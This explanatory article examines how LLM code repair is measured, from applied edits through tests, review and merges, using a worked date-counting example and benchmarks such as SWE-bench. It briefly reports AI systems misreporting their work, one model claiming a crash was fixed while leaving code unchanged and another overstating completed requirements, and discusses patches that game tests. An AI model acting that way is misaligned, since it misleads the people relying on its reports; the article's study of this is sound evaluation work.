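# Does the fix work? Measuring LLM code repair by tests and review instead of by edits applied

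## From a proposed edit to a fixed defect

Automated program repair uses software to correct faults in other software. A repair tool receives a faulty program, usually with a bug report or a failing test, and proposes a change to the source code. Researchers have built such tools for well over a decade. Many recent ones rely on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large collections of text and code and can generate both. Some run as agents, in which the model reads files, runs commands and revises its edit several times before submitting it.

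Evaluations of LLM code repair tools usually report a success rate, the share of attempted repairs that worked, but they differ in what they count as "worked". A proposed edit must pass several stages before anyone can call the defect fixed, and an evaluator who stops at an early stage can get a much higher rate than one who checks every stage.

### One fault and five patches

A booking program might have a function that should count the days in a date range, including the first and last. For 1 to 3 March, it should return 3. The code computes `max(0, end - start)`, which subtracts the start date from the end date and replaces any negative result with 0, so it returns 2. The project also requires a reversed range, such as 3 to 1 March, to count as 0 days. The faulty code already does this, and a repair must preserve this behavior.

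A patch is a proposed change to source code, usually written as a list of lines to remove and add. The developers' own fix for a defect is the reference patch, or gold patch. Here it returns 0 if the end date comes before the start date, and `end - start + 1` otherwise. A repair tool that has never seen this fix proposes five patches:

- A changes the formula, but misquotes the surrounding lines of the file.
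- B adds a line that writes the two dates to a log.
- C returns 3 if the dates are exactly 1 and 3 March, and uses the old formula for everything else.
- D returns `max(0, end - start) + 1`.
- E returns `max(0, end - start + 1)`.

### The stages

Once the tool has produced a patch, another program has to apply it to the code. Patch files quote a few unchanged lines around each change so that this program can find the right place. If those lines don't match the file, the program may reject the patch, as it does with A. That rejection is not evidence that the formula in the patch is wrong. *DebugHarness* (2026), which describes a repair system modelled on how people use debuggers, treats such rejections as formatting problems. Before applying a patch, the system searches the source file for the closest match to the quoted lines and corrects the patch to fit.

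Patches B, C, D and E are all applied edits, meaning that a program successfully wrote them into the code, whatever their effect. *SoK* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of tools that repair security vulnerabilities, measures the same thing under the name "patch restoration rate" and warns that an applied patch may leave the vulnerability in place.

Next the project has to build, meaning the compiler must turn the source code into a program that runs. All four applied patches build. On harder projects, many patches fail at this stage. In *LLVM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of issues in the LLVM compiler, agents' patches applied in 37% of cases on average, built in 22% and passed the tests in 6%.

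The tests are run next. The target test calls the function with 1 and 3 March and requires the answer 3. It is a fail-to-pass test, which fails on the faulty code and passes once the reference patch is in place. B fails it because adding a log line leaves the answer at 2, while C, D and E pass. A regression test, or pass-to-pass test, passes before the fix and must still pass after it. The one here calls the function with 3 and 1 March and requires 0. D fails it because it replaces the negative result with 0 before adding 1, so it returns 1 for every reversed range.

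Many evaluations stop there. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 issues from Python projects on GitHub. They count an issue as resolved if the patch applies and all the tests chosen for the task pass, so C and E are both resolved. The harness is the software that applies the patch, runs the tests and determines from their output whether the issue is resolved. Other evaluators use a similar term for a stricter standard. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) reserves "fully resolved" for a security patch that builds, withstands ten runs of each known exploit, passes the project's existing tests and also passes the test that the developers wrote for their own fix.

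A held-out test catches C. Suppose the evaluator has kept back a test for a same-day range, 1 March to 1 March, where the answer should be 1. C falls back on the old formula and returns 0. A test counts as held out only if its content and results stay hidden from the tool until it has chosen its final patch. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how 33 studies judged patches, holds that even a bare "pass" or "fail" influences the patch if the tool then tries again. A tool that produced C could respond to the failure by adding a second special case.

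A reviewer can also read the patch and judge whether it is correct. Researchers often do this themselves. In *DynaFix* (2025), which presents another repair tool, two authors separately compared each test-passing patch with the developers' version. They accepted different code if it made an equivalent repair, and discussed any disagreements. For *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), Zheng, Li and colleagues instead recruited active LLVM developers and maintainers to judge the patches. Their best agent passed the tests on 52% of issues, but no agent produced a fix that the experts considered valid on more than 21%.

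Finally, a maintainer, a person responsible for the project's code, may merge the patch into the project. A maintainer may reject a correct patch because it is hard to read or lacks a test, and may merge an incorrect one by mistake. Patches written by people face the same review. When LLVM's developers first submitted the fixes that Zheng and colleagues later collected, reviewers accepted fewer than half without further corrections.

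The table gives the answer that each patch returns. The bottom row counts the patches that have passed every check up to that column.

| Patch | Applied? | Target test: 1 to 3 March, should be 3 | Regression test: 3 to 1 March, should be 0 | Held-out test: 1 to 1 March, should be 1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | – | – | – | – |
| B | yes | 2 (fail) | 0 | 0 (fail) | no |
| C | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 (fail) | no |
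| D | yes | 3 | 1 (fail) | 1 | no |
| E | yes | 3 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Passed so far | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

So the same five patches score 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%, and nobody has miscounted.

All these percentages are shares of patches, but an evaluator can also calculate a fifth figure, the share of defects repaired. Hu and colleagues let the learning-based tools in their comparison propose 50 patches for each vulnerability. Their "success rate" is the share of vulnerabilities for which at least one patch matches the developers' fix or is equivalent to it. By that measure, the day-counting tool scores 100%, because one of its five attempts repaired the only defect. The figure fairly measures what the tool can produce, but it is less useful to someone who has to pick a patch, because C and E have identical results on the two supplied tests.

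### Plausible and correct

A patch is plausible if it passes a stated set of tests, though it may still be wrong. It is correct if it gives the required behaviour on all relevant inputs and breaks nothing that should stay the same. C and E are both plausible under the two supplied tests, but only E is correct, which accounts for the gap between 40% and 20%.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the output of three repair tools that predate LLMs and found that most of the reported repairs they checked were not correct fixes. One of the tools, GenProg, had reportedly repaired 55 of 105 defects. For 37 of those 55, no reported patch gave the right outputs even on the test inputs. These patches had been accepted because some test scripts checked only that the program exited without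 an error code and ignored its output. The other 18 defects had a plausible patch, meaning one that gave the right outputs on the test inputs, but only 2 had a correct one. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting functionality, which can stop a program from misbehaving in a test.

Calling a patch "plausible" means little until the evaluator names the tests. C, for example, is no longer plausible once the same-day test is added to the suite. Authors also define the word differently. *ComPass* (2026) calls a patch plausible if it passes the original test suite, and overfitting if it is plausible but not equivalent to the developers' intended fix. An overfitting patch satisfies the tests without meeting the requirement behind them. Hu and colleagues, who write about vulnerabilities, call a patch plausible if it has passed validation "from a security perspective".

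A patch can be correct without matching the developers' wording. E has no explicit check for reversed ranges but still does what the reference patch does. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct, in which 45 differed in their text from the developers' patches and some changed a different part of the code. An evaluator who required a textual match would make a false rejection by counting E, a correct patch, as a failure. The 40% score contains the opposite mistake, a false acceptance, because it counts C as a success.

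### Why passing tests cannot settle the matter

The two supplied tests cover two pairs of dates, but the function can receive 365 × 365 = 133,225 pairs within a single 365-day year. C is wrong on 66,794 of them, every same-day or forward range except the one in the target test. D is wrong on all 66,430 reversed ranges. C passes both tests but gives slightly more wrong answers than D, which fails one. A test suite checks only a sample of a program's behaviour, and that sample can be very unrepresentative if the patch's author, human or machine, knew what was in it.

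In *The Humble Programmer* (1972), Dijkstra wrote that testing can be very effective at revealing bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes some exceptions. If a function has a finite set of inputs, one can try them all, and a computer can easily make 133,225 calls, for example. One can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that a correct answer for one member of a class guarantees correct answers for the rest, and test one member of each class.

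Testing cannot prove that E matches the reference patch for every range, but the proof is short. Let *k* be the number of days from start to end, a whole number that is negative for a reversed range. If *k* is 0 or more, both E and the reference patch return *k* + 1. If *k* is −1 or less, then *k* + 1 is at most 0, so E returns 0, as does the reference patch. This argument does not work for C, because C's answer depends on the particular dates as well as on *k*. Treating 1 to 3 March as typical of all forward ranges lets C through, and only someone who reads C's code or tries another range will notice the mistake.

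Trying all 133,225 pairs also requires knowing the right answer for each one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides every test into an input, the program, its output and an oracle, the part that decides whether the output is right. In the target test, the oracle is an assertion, a line of code that requires the result to equal 3. A written specification, a reference program or a human reviewer can also serve as the oracle. With the reference patch as oracle, an evaluator can use differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares their behavior. E and the reference patch behave the same on every date pair in the year.

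An oracle can be wrong, and Mughal and Bilal argue that a verdict deserves no more trust than the source behind it. Suppose a tool writes new tests by running the existing function and recording its outputs. It will record 0 for a reversed range, which is right, and 2 for 1 to 3 March, which is wrong because of the bug. Every correct patch will then fail. Wu and colleagues describe this danger in repair systems that copy assertions from the buggy program, and add that running more tests samples more behaviour but doesn't verify the expected outputs. A reference patch is a better source but still imperfect, because it may include incidental choices that the requirement leaves open.

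People can also disagree about what the program should do. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines an oracle narrowly, as whatever gives the expected result of a particular test on a particular version of the code, and concedes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. An engineer might reasonably hold that a reversed range is a user's mistake and should produce an error message. By that standard, both E and the reference patch are wrong, so calling E correct means accepting the project's rule about reversed ranges. A study that Wu and colleagues describe measured such disagreement. Five professional developers assessed each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on 118.

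Evaluators hold four positions on which stage should count as success. Some count edits that a tool applied or that a developer accepted or merged; counting applied edits gives 80% on the five patches. Others run the project's target and regression tests and get 40%. A stricter group also checks behaviour that the supplied tests miss, which lowers the figure to 20%. The last group asks whether a maintainer would merge the change, which gives 20% if the maintainer likes E and 0% if the maintainer would prefer an explicit check for reversed ranges.

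## The case for counting edits that were applied, accepted or merged

Applied edits can be counted before anyone has run the repaired program, while merged changes can be counted only after a person has decided to keep them. Both counts record what happened to an edit, but neither measures what the repaired code does.

### Who counts what

Hu and colleagues define their patch restoration rate as the percentage of candidate patches that apply successfully. *LLVM-Bench* reports the same ratio as "%Applied". Other measures count output at an earlier stage. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at Meta that tries to edit code so that a failing test passes. The paper's benchmark measures include the patch generation rate, the share of tasks on which the agent produces a patch at all, even one that doesn't apply. Code-editing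 benchmarks often report a similar measure, the share of a model's replies that follow the required edit format.

Other counts depend on what happens to an edit afterwards. Makers of tools that respond to warnings from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, can count the warnings that disappear. Makers of coding assistants can count the suggestions that programmers accept. Agents working on GitHub are usually measured by the share of their pull requests, or proposed sets of changes, that projects merge.

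Much of the evidence on merging comes from *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents in 116,211 repositories. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 of them, from the more popular projects, and finds that 71.48% were merged. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) counts 8,106 pull requests meant to fix something, of which projects merged 65.0%, closed 26.1% without merging and left 8.9% open.

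Companies can do the same with their own code. Meta's engineers call merging a change "landing" it. Over three months, they reviewed 80% of the fixes the repair agent generated and landed 31.5% of those they reviewed, or 25.5% of all the fixes generated.

### What the counts are good for

Checking whether a patch applies takes very little work. A text-matching program can do it, and the check is the same for Python, C++ or a configuration file. It also needs no tests, which matters because many projects have none that work. When Hu and colleagues assembled 144 vulnerabilities from 23 C and C++ programs, they could collect usable test cases for only 11 of the programs, covering 68 of the vulnerabilities. An evaluation that required running each project's tests would have excluded the other 76, more than half of the collection.

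The count also shows where a repair tool fails, which a resolution rate alone does not. *LLVM-Bench* ran 36 combinations of models and techniques on 423 compiler issues and sorted the incorrect patches by where they failed. Only 35.77% of them could be applied and only 17.88% compiled. (The paper's text presents the second figure as a share of the applied patches, but the build rates in its tables fit only a share of all the incorrect ones.) Out of every 100 incorrect patches, about 64 could not be applied and 18 were applied but broke the build. Another 10 compiled but changed different files from the reference patch, and 7 changed the right files but the wrong lines. Fewer than 1 in 100 changed the right lines and then failed the tests.

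Finding such a breakdown can quickly lead to better results, because the cause may have little to do with debugging skill. Maddila and colleagues gave a large Llama model 210 tasks, each with the file to edit and instructions derived from the engineers' own fix, and varied the patch format. With detailed instructions and the unified diff, the standard format for patch files, the model's edits made the failing test pass on 30% of tasks. With a search-and-replace format, in which the model quotes the code to find and then writes its replacement, they did so on 53%. Maddila and colleagues explain that models writing unified diffs make up line numbers that may not exist in the file. A team that saw only the 30% might have looked for a better model instead of changing the format.

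Checking whether a patch applies is also a sensible first filter. The ensemble method in *LLVM-Bench* takes patches from twelve agent set-ups, discards those that fail to apply or build, removes duplicates and asks a language model to choose among the rest. It resolved up to 21.99% of the issues, while picking at random from the same twelve patches resolved 7.33%. Filtering accounts for only part of that gain, but it needs the fewest resources of any step.

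The argument for counting acceptance is a different one, and I think stronger for tools already in use.

A merged edit records a decision by someone who has to work with the code. Meta's agent sends a fix to an engineer only after the fix has passed the failing test, static analysis and a language model trained to spot patches that engineers would dislike. Engineers still landed only about a quarter of the fixes. An engineer who knows the project may, for example, reject a patch that passes its tests by using an outdated library. The landing rate can also understate a tool's value, because a fix that an engineer rewrites may never count as landed. Some engineers told Maddila and colleagues that a partly correct fix had given them a good starting point.

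### Applied and resolved

The first results on SWE-bench show how misleading an application rate can be. They are now out of date, as *LLVM-Bench* reports that the best recent systems score nearly 95% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the original tasks. But Jimenez and colleagues reported both measures for the same models on the same issues, so the two can be compared directly. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

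| Model | Applied | Resolved | Resolved as a share of applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Llama 13b | 53.62% | 0.70% | 1.3% |
| SWE-Llama 7b | 51.74% | 0.70% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.56% | 3.79% | 8.1% |
| Claude 2 | 43.07% | 1.97% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 26.90% | 1.31% | 4.9% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 26.33% | 0.17% | 0.6% |

Jimenez and colleagues trained Code Llama further on about 10,000 issues and their fixes to make SWE-Llama, a model that writes patch files. The 13b version had more patches successfully applied than any other model, but it was one of the worst at resolving issues. It resolved about a third as many as Claude 2 and less than a fifth as many as Claude 3 Opus, so application rate would have been a poor basis for choosing a model.

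Many of the applied patches did nothing useful, and some did harm. In a separate run, Claude 2 received the files that the reference patch edits, and Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 of its applied patches by their test results. Only 110 resolved the issue. Another 471 passed none of the fail-to-pass tests and broke nothing, like the booking program's patch B, which only adds a log line. A further 436 passed none of those tests and also broke at least one regression test. An application rate counts those 436 as successes, although they left the project worse off.

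Newer models show the same reversal. When *LLVM-Bench* ran the agent framework SWE-agent with a DeepSeek model, 55.32% of patches applied and the agent resolved 7.80% of issues. With a Grok model, only 43.26% applied, but the agent resolved 10.87%.

An early count can also miss a real improvement. Maddila and colleagues tested their agent on 123 past test failures, first without feedback and then with test results after each edit. The share of failures it solved in one attempt rose from 28.5% to 43.9%, while its patch generation rate barely changed, from 87.2% to 87.0%.

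Hu and colleagues followed security patches through every stage. The first three columns below count candidate patches, and the last column gives their success rate, which is based on vulnerabilities. To pass the tests, a patch had to stop the known exploit and pass any available functional tests.

| Tool | Applied | Compiled | Passed the tests | Vulnerabilities correctly repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
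| VulMaster | 3,197 of 4,050 (78.9%) | 564 (13.9%) | 66 (1.6%) | 2 of 81 |
| VQM | 2,829 of 4,050 (69.9%) | 479 (11.8%) | 31 (0.8%) | 0 of 81 |
| VulRepair | 2,695 of 4,050 (66.5%) | 507 (12.5%) | 175 (4.3%) | 0 of 81 |
| VRepair | 1,269 of 4,050 (31.3%) | 106 (2.6%) | 10 (0.2%) | 0 of 81 |
| SeqTrans | 750 of 750 (100%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1 (0.1%) | 1 of 15 |
| VulnFix | 25 of 25 (100%) | 25 (100%) | 24 (96%) | 14 of 135 |

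SeqTrans has a 100% application rate, but 744 of its 750 patches don't compile. VulnFix, which uses program analysis instead of a trained model, also scores 100%, but the rate is calculated over candidate patches, so it leaves out the 110 of 135 vulnerabilities for which VulnFix produced no patch. The table also gives some reason to distrust tests. VulRepair passed them far more often than VulMaster did, but only VulMaster repaired anything correctly.

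Counting cleared warnings has a similar weakness, because a tool can clear a warning by deleting the line that caused it or by adding a comment that tells the analyser to ignore that line.

### When does a patch count as applied?

Whether a patch counts as applied depends on the harness. By default, `git apply` requires the quoted context lines to match the file, and it rejects the whole patch if any part doesn't fit. The older `patch` program can apply the parts that fit and set the others aside, which leaves the code partly edited. Its "fuzz" setting is the maximum number of context lines at the edge of a change that it can ignore when looking for the right place.

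*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) uses both programs, running `git apply` first and, if that fails, `patch` with a fuzz setting of 5. Patch files usually include three lines of context on each side of a change, so a setting of 5 lets `patch` ignore all of them. It could well apply the booking program's patch A, which misquotes the lines around its change. The application rate for the five patches would then rise from 80% to 100% with no change to the patches.

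The SWE-bench harness goes further and repairs patches that fail to apply. It removes unnecessary context lines, recalculates the line counts in the headers and tries again. Of the 988 Claude 2 patches that applied, 302 needed this repair. Without it, Claude 2's application rate would have been about 30% instead of 43%. For ChatGPT-3.5, 363 of the 604 applied patches needed repair, and the rate would have been about 11% instead of 26%.

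Leniency is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know whether the model found the right change, because software can easily correct a wrong line count. It is less reasonable for testing whether the tool works unaided. Leniency can also put an edit in the wrong place. Hu and colleagues report wrong context in 2,548 of VulMaster's 4,050 patches, yet 3,197 applied. At least 1,695 patches must be in both groups, so "applied" here seems to include many edits with the wrong context.

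### What a merge shows

A merge is better evidence than an applied edit, because someone could have refused it. But merge rates depend heavily on which pull requests the researcher includes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* gives GitHub Copilot a merge rate of 43.04%, the lowest of any agent, while *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives it 68.0%. Both studies use AIDev, but the second keeps only closed pull requests from projects with permissive licences, and only those that received a review or comment from someone other than their creator. Leaving out open pull requests would alone raise the merge rate among the 8,106 attempted fixes from 65% to 71%.

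The ranking of agents also differs between studies. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* puts Cursor slightly ahead of Claude Code, at 74.5% to 71.9%. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that the odds of a merge are about three times as high for Claude as for Cursor. People may also use the agents differently. A developer who reads an agent's patch before opening a pull request will discard some failures, which are then not counted in the merge rate.

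A rejection is weak evidence that a patch was wrong. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) traces 35.7% of 353 rejections to an observable failure by the agent and 31.2% to the project's workflow, and leaves the other 33.1% unexplained. Among fixes that projects closed without merging, the most common reported reason was that another pull request had already resolved the issue (22.1%). Failing tests accounted for 18.1%, and incorrect or incomplete fixes for 15.3%.

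Acceptance can be just as hard to interpret. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8% of the agent pull requests in its sample, and that 54.9% of the merged ones went in as a single commit without later revision, compared with 58.5% for people's pull requests. The study interprets this as a sign of baseline trust in the agents' code, but light review would produce the same numbers. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) gives a reason to suspect light review, citing a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no recorded human review. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. A controlled review, in which experts judge patches under set conditions, avoids this uncertainty.

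A merge rate also doesn't measure what happens to the code after the merge. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days each, looking for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes and edited at least one of the same files. They found a candidate for 22.9% of the merges. A later fix can edit the same file without correcting the agent's change, so they had a language model check whether each candidate did correct it. That left 4.5% of the merges. A person rechecked a sample of the model's positive verdicts and agreed with 90% of them.

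Under the same procedure, 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges over a shared period needed a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The pull requests date from late 2024 to mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

The sample includes new features and other changes as well as repairs, so the 4.5% is not the share of merged repairs that were wrong. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also treat the rate as a minimum, because their method misses fixes that came after 30 days, touched only other files or formed part of a pull request with another label. They don't count reverts, in which a project undoes a change, as a separate category, so they would miss any revert that nobody labelled as a fix, as well as any fault that nobody had noticed yet. The comparison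 between agents and people is more reliable than either rate, because both groups went through the same filters.

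## The case for running the project's tests

A test runs the patched code and checks what it does, whereas a merge records what someone thought of the patch. Evaluators who rely on tests mostly follow SWE-bench's 2023 procedure, in which a model tries to fix issues that a project has already fixed. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of coding agents, ran Claude Opus 4.7's patches through a SWE-bench harness, which counted 27 of 50 tasks as resolved.

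### How an old fix becomes a task

Each SWE-bench task began as a merged pull request. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved a GitHub issue and changed a test file. A changed test file suggests that the developers wrote a test for the issue. This filter left 11,407 candidates.

They then split each candidate into a test patch, which contains the changes to test files, and a reference patch, which contains all the other changes. The model receives the issue and the code from before the pull request. The issue text omits comments posted after the developers' first commit, because those might describe the solution.

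The old code also had to run, and software from several years ago may need old versions of Python and other libraries, so Jimenez and colleagues built an environment by hand for each release of each project. They installed the old code there, added the test patch and ran the tests twice, first without the reference patch and then with it. Tests that changed from fail to pass became the fail-to-pass tests, and tests that passed both times became the regression tests. The benchmark ignores any test that failed with the reference patch.

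Jimenez and colleagues kept a candidate only if it had at least one fail-to-pass test. They also discarded candidates that wouldn't install or run, and those whose first test run produced errors typical of a missing function or class. Such errors suggest that the tests use a name the developers invented for their fix, which nobody could guess from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks, about 1 in 40 of the original pull requests.

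The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests. The regression tests come only from the test files that the pull request changed, so a patch could break code that those files don't test and still pass.

### How the harness reaches a verdict

For each patch that a model submits, the harness does the following:

1. It restores the project to its state before the original pull request and installs it in the matching environment.
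2. It applies the test patch.
3. It applies the model's patch, after trying to repair the patch file if necessary. A patch that still doesn't apply scores zero.
4. It runs the test files named in the test patch and saves the output as a log.
5. It converts the log into a list of tests and results, using a parser written for that project.
6. It compares this list with the task's fail-to-pass and regression tests, and marks the issue as resolved only if every one of them passed.

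A test missing from the log counts as a failure. Without that rule, a patch could crash the test program halfway through, and the tests that hadn't run yet wouldn't count against it. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the name and result of every test along with the logs, so that anyone checking a score can tell a completed run from one with skipped tests or a parser error.

The model works from the issue and the old code. The research group Epoch AI compares these inputs to what a maintainer would see. The model never sees the tests that came with the developers' fix.

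Some of the 2,294 tasks were unfair. OpenAI, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), lists three problems: some tests required details that the issue didn't mention, some issues had several reasonable interpretations, and some tests could fail because of the operating system or Python version. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three judging each one independently. The 500 it kept became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on Verified, partly because some of its tests still reject correct patches.

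### Why evaluators prefer tests

Tests are repeatable. Two evaluators who run the same tests on a patch in the same environment should get the same verdict, whereas two reviewers may well disagree. The environment matters, as OpenAI's third problem shows. If an evaluator publishes the patches and tests without it, others may be unable to reproduce the score.

Tests are also easy to reuse. Screening the tasks for Verified took 5,097 individual reviews, but the engineers didn't have to repeat them for each new model because they were reviewing tasks rather than patches. Each run produces new patches to review. *LLVM-Bench* tried 36 combinations of models and techniques on 423 issues each, for a total of 15,228 attempts, far more than a panel of compiler experts could read.

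Most importantly, a test checks behaviour. In one SWE-bench task, the documentation generator Sphinx formatted a section incorrectly when a setting was on. A SWE-Llama patch edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. Someone checking only which function the patch changed would have found nothing wrong. A test that generated documentation with the setting off caught the mistake.

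For the same reason, tests can accept a fix that looks nothing like the developers' version. In another SWE-bench issue, `HuberRegressor`, a statistical model in the scikit-learn library, raised an error when given true-or-false data. The developers changed the arguments to an existing validation function so that it converted the data to numbers. Claude 2 wrote a new function to do the conversion. Jimenez and colleagues thought the developers' solution was simpler, but Claude 2's patch also passed the tests.

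### Comparing text instead

An evaluator who doesn't want to run the code can compare a patch with the reference patch. Exact match accepts a patch only if the two are identical. Similarity scores such as BLEU, developed for machine translation, give partial credit for short sequences that appear in both texts. Neither method needs a working environment, and both take almost no time.

Exact match would have rejected about a quarter of the correct patches in the study that Wu and colleagues cite, and the proportion can be much higher. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave three models the descriptions of 212 past changes to C projects and asked them to write the code. Two doctoral students inspected the results by hand and judged 69 of GPT-4o's patches correct, of which 49 differed from the developers' code.

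Similarity scores avoid an all-or-nothing verdict, but they can rank a wrong patch above a right one. Suppose the booking program's developers had chosen patch E, `max(0, end - start + 1)`, as their own fix. Patch D, `max(0, end - start) + 1`, has the same ten symbols with one bracket moved, and seven of its nine pairs of neighbouring symbols also appear in E. The expression `0 if end < start else end - start + 1` is a correct fix, but only four of its ten pairs appear in E. A score based on shared pairs would therefore rank D above this correct fix, even though D fails the regression test.

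### Why one kind of test is not enough

Used alone, either fail-to-pass tests or regression tests can approve a bad patch.

An empty patch passes every regression test, because regression tests are by definition ones that the unrepaired code already passes. In the study by Chong and colleagues, GPT-4o left the code untouched in 15 of the 212 changes, Ministral3 in 26 and Qwen3-Coder in 47. One task asked for a fix to a possible crash in three hash table functions. GPT-4o returned all three unchanged, with a statement that the problem had been fixed.

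Chong and colleagues tested the patches with each project's own test suite, but developers often hadn't added a test for the change, so the suite contained only regression tests that could pass without the fix. GPT-4o's patches passed all 56 of the suites available for FFmpeg, a video-processing project, yet the inspectors accepted only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg patches, so at least 46 of the patches that passed were wrong. Some of the 46 may have been real but mistaken attempts, because Chong and colleagues don't report test results for the empty patches separately. All three models are old or small, but a newer model's empty patch would pass the same regression tests.

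The SWE-bench results show how much the fail-to-pass tests matter. Of the 1,078 Claude 2 patches that applied in the run described earlier, 55% passed every regression test, but only 10% resolved the issue.

Dropping the regression tests would have caused a smaller error. Of the 136 patches that passed every fail-to-pass test, 26, or nearly one in five, broke something that had worked before. For example, Chong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to add support for escaped backslashes to the parser generator packcc. Its patch also deleted the code that handled three other characters, which made the project's test suite fail.

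Wu and colleagues recommend reporting results on the target tests separately from results on tests of existing behaviour. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents look for bugs in interactive software and try to fix them. Fifteen agents passed the tests of existing behaviour on 97.5% to 100% of tasks, but even the best agent passed the target tests on only 59%. Readers couldn't tell from the overall pass rate alone that the agents often failed to fix the target bug but rarely broke anything else.

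*WideSWE* (2026), which sets tasks that involve several code repositories, found an even wider gap. One configuration using a Gemini model passed 97.18% of regression tests but only 8.67% of fail-to-pass tests. All seven configurations passed a larger share of regression tests when fixing bugs than when adding features, sometimes by a wide margin. One GPT configuration, for example, passed 99.69% on bug fixes and 87.44% on features. Regression results from feature work may therefore be unreliable for judging a repair tool.

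### Tests passed and tasks completed

Under SWE-bench's strict rule, a patch that passes 51 of 52 tests gets the same result as one that doesn't apply. Some benchmarks therefore also report the share of tests passed, which gives credit for partial progress and can be very different from the share of tasks solved.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark of 101 development assignments in 101 real code repositories. Each assignment puts an agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a short briefing, must find the remaining requirements by consulting colleagues and company records, and then writes the code. Hidden tests check whether the code works. The two leading models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

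The trade-press report by Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, gives the results by model:

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

One failed test is enough to leave an assignment incomplete. If an assignment had six tests and an agent had an independent 63% chance of passing each, it would pass all six only about 6% of the time. Real tests aren't independent, since one mistake can cause several to fail, but an agent has more chances to miss a requirement when an assignment has more of them. These assignments are large, with reference solutions that add nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average, according to Cornelißen.

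A model can pass a larger share of tests without finishing more work. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start, both passed about 16 percentage points more of the fail-to-pass tests, but neither completed any more assignments.

The agents' own reports could not replace testing. Claude Opus 5.5 reported completing 826 requirements, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests.

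SWE-CoWork covers general development, so the gap between the two measures is probably wider there than for a typical bug fix. The median SWE-bench task has a single fail-to-pass test, so the share passed can only be 0% or 100%, and the two measures can differ only if the patch breaks a regression test.

The share of tests passed also depends on which tests the evaluator counts. In a task with one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests, an empty patch passes 98% of the tests. One comparison in *WideSWE* uses 2,532 fail-to-pass tests and 18,051 regression tests, so leaving the code alone would pass 88% of them all. *SWE-Residual* (2026), a benchmark in which agents continue another agent's unfinished work, warns that the pass rate doesn't measure how much of the work is done, because some tests pass before anyone starts. In one of its two sets of tasks, 88 of the 165 unfinished states had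 only one to three failing tests, but those tests may cover the hardest part of the job.

The method of averaging also affects the score. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) calculates the share of fail-to-pass tests passed for each task, then averages over the tasks. WideSWE's test-level rates pool all the tests, which gives more weight to repositories with many tests. SWE-bench tasks have 9.1 fail-to-pass tests on average, but one has 1,633. In a pooled score, that one task out of 2,294 would count for about 8% of the total.

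The share of tests passed helps the developer of a repair tool see whether a change to the tool has brought it closer to a solution. To report how many defects the tool repaired, an evaluator needs the share of tasks on which every required test passed.

### One attempt or several

A repair tool can produce a different patch each time it runs. The measure pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task passes all its tests, averaged over the tasks. If the tool has made *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them passed, an evaluator can estimate it as:

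pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is therefore the chance that *k* attempts, chosen at random, all fail.

The booking program had five patches. C and E passed both supplied tests, but only E was correct. The table applies the formula twice, first counting patches that passed the tests (*c* = 2) and then counting correct patches (*c* = 1).

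| Attempts (*k*) | At least one passes the supplied tests | At least one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 60% |
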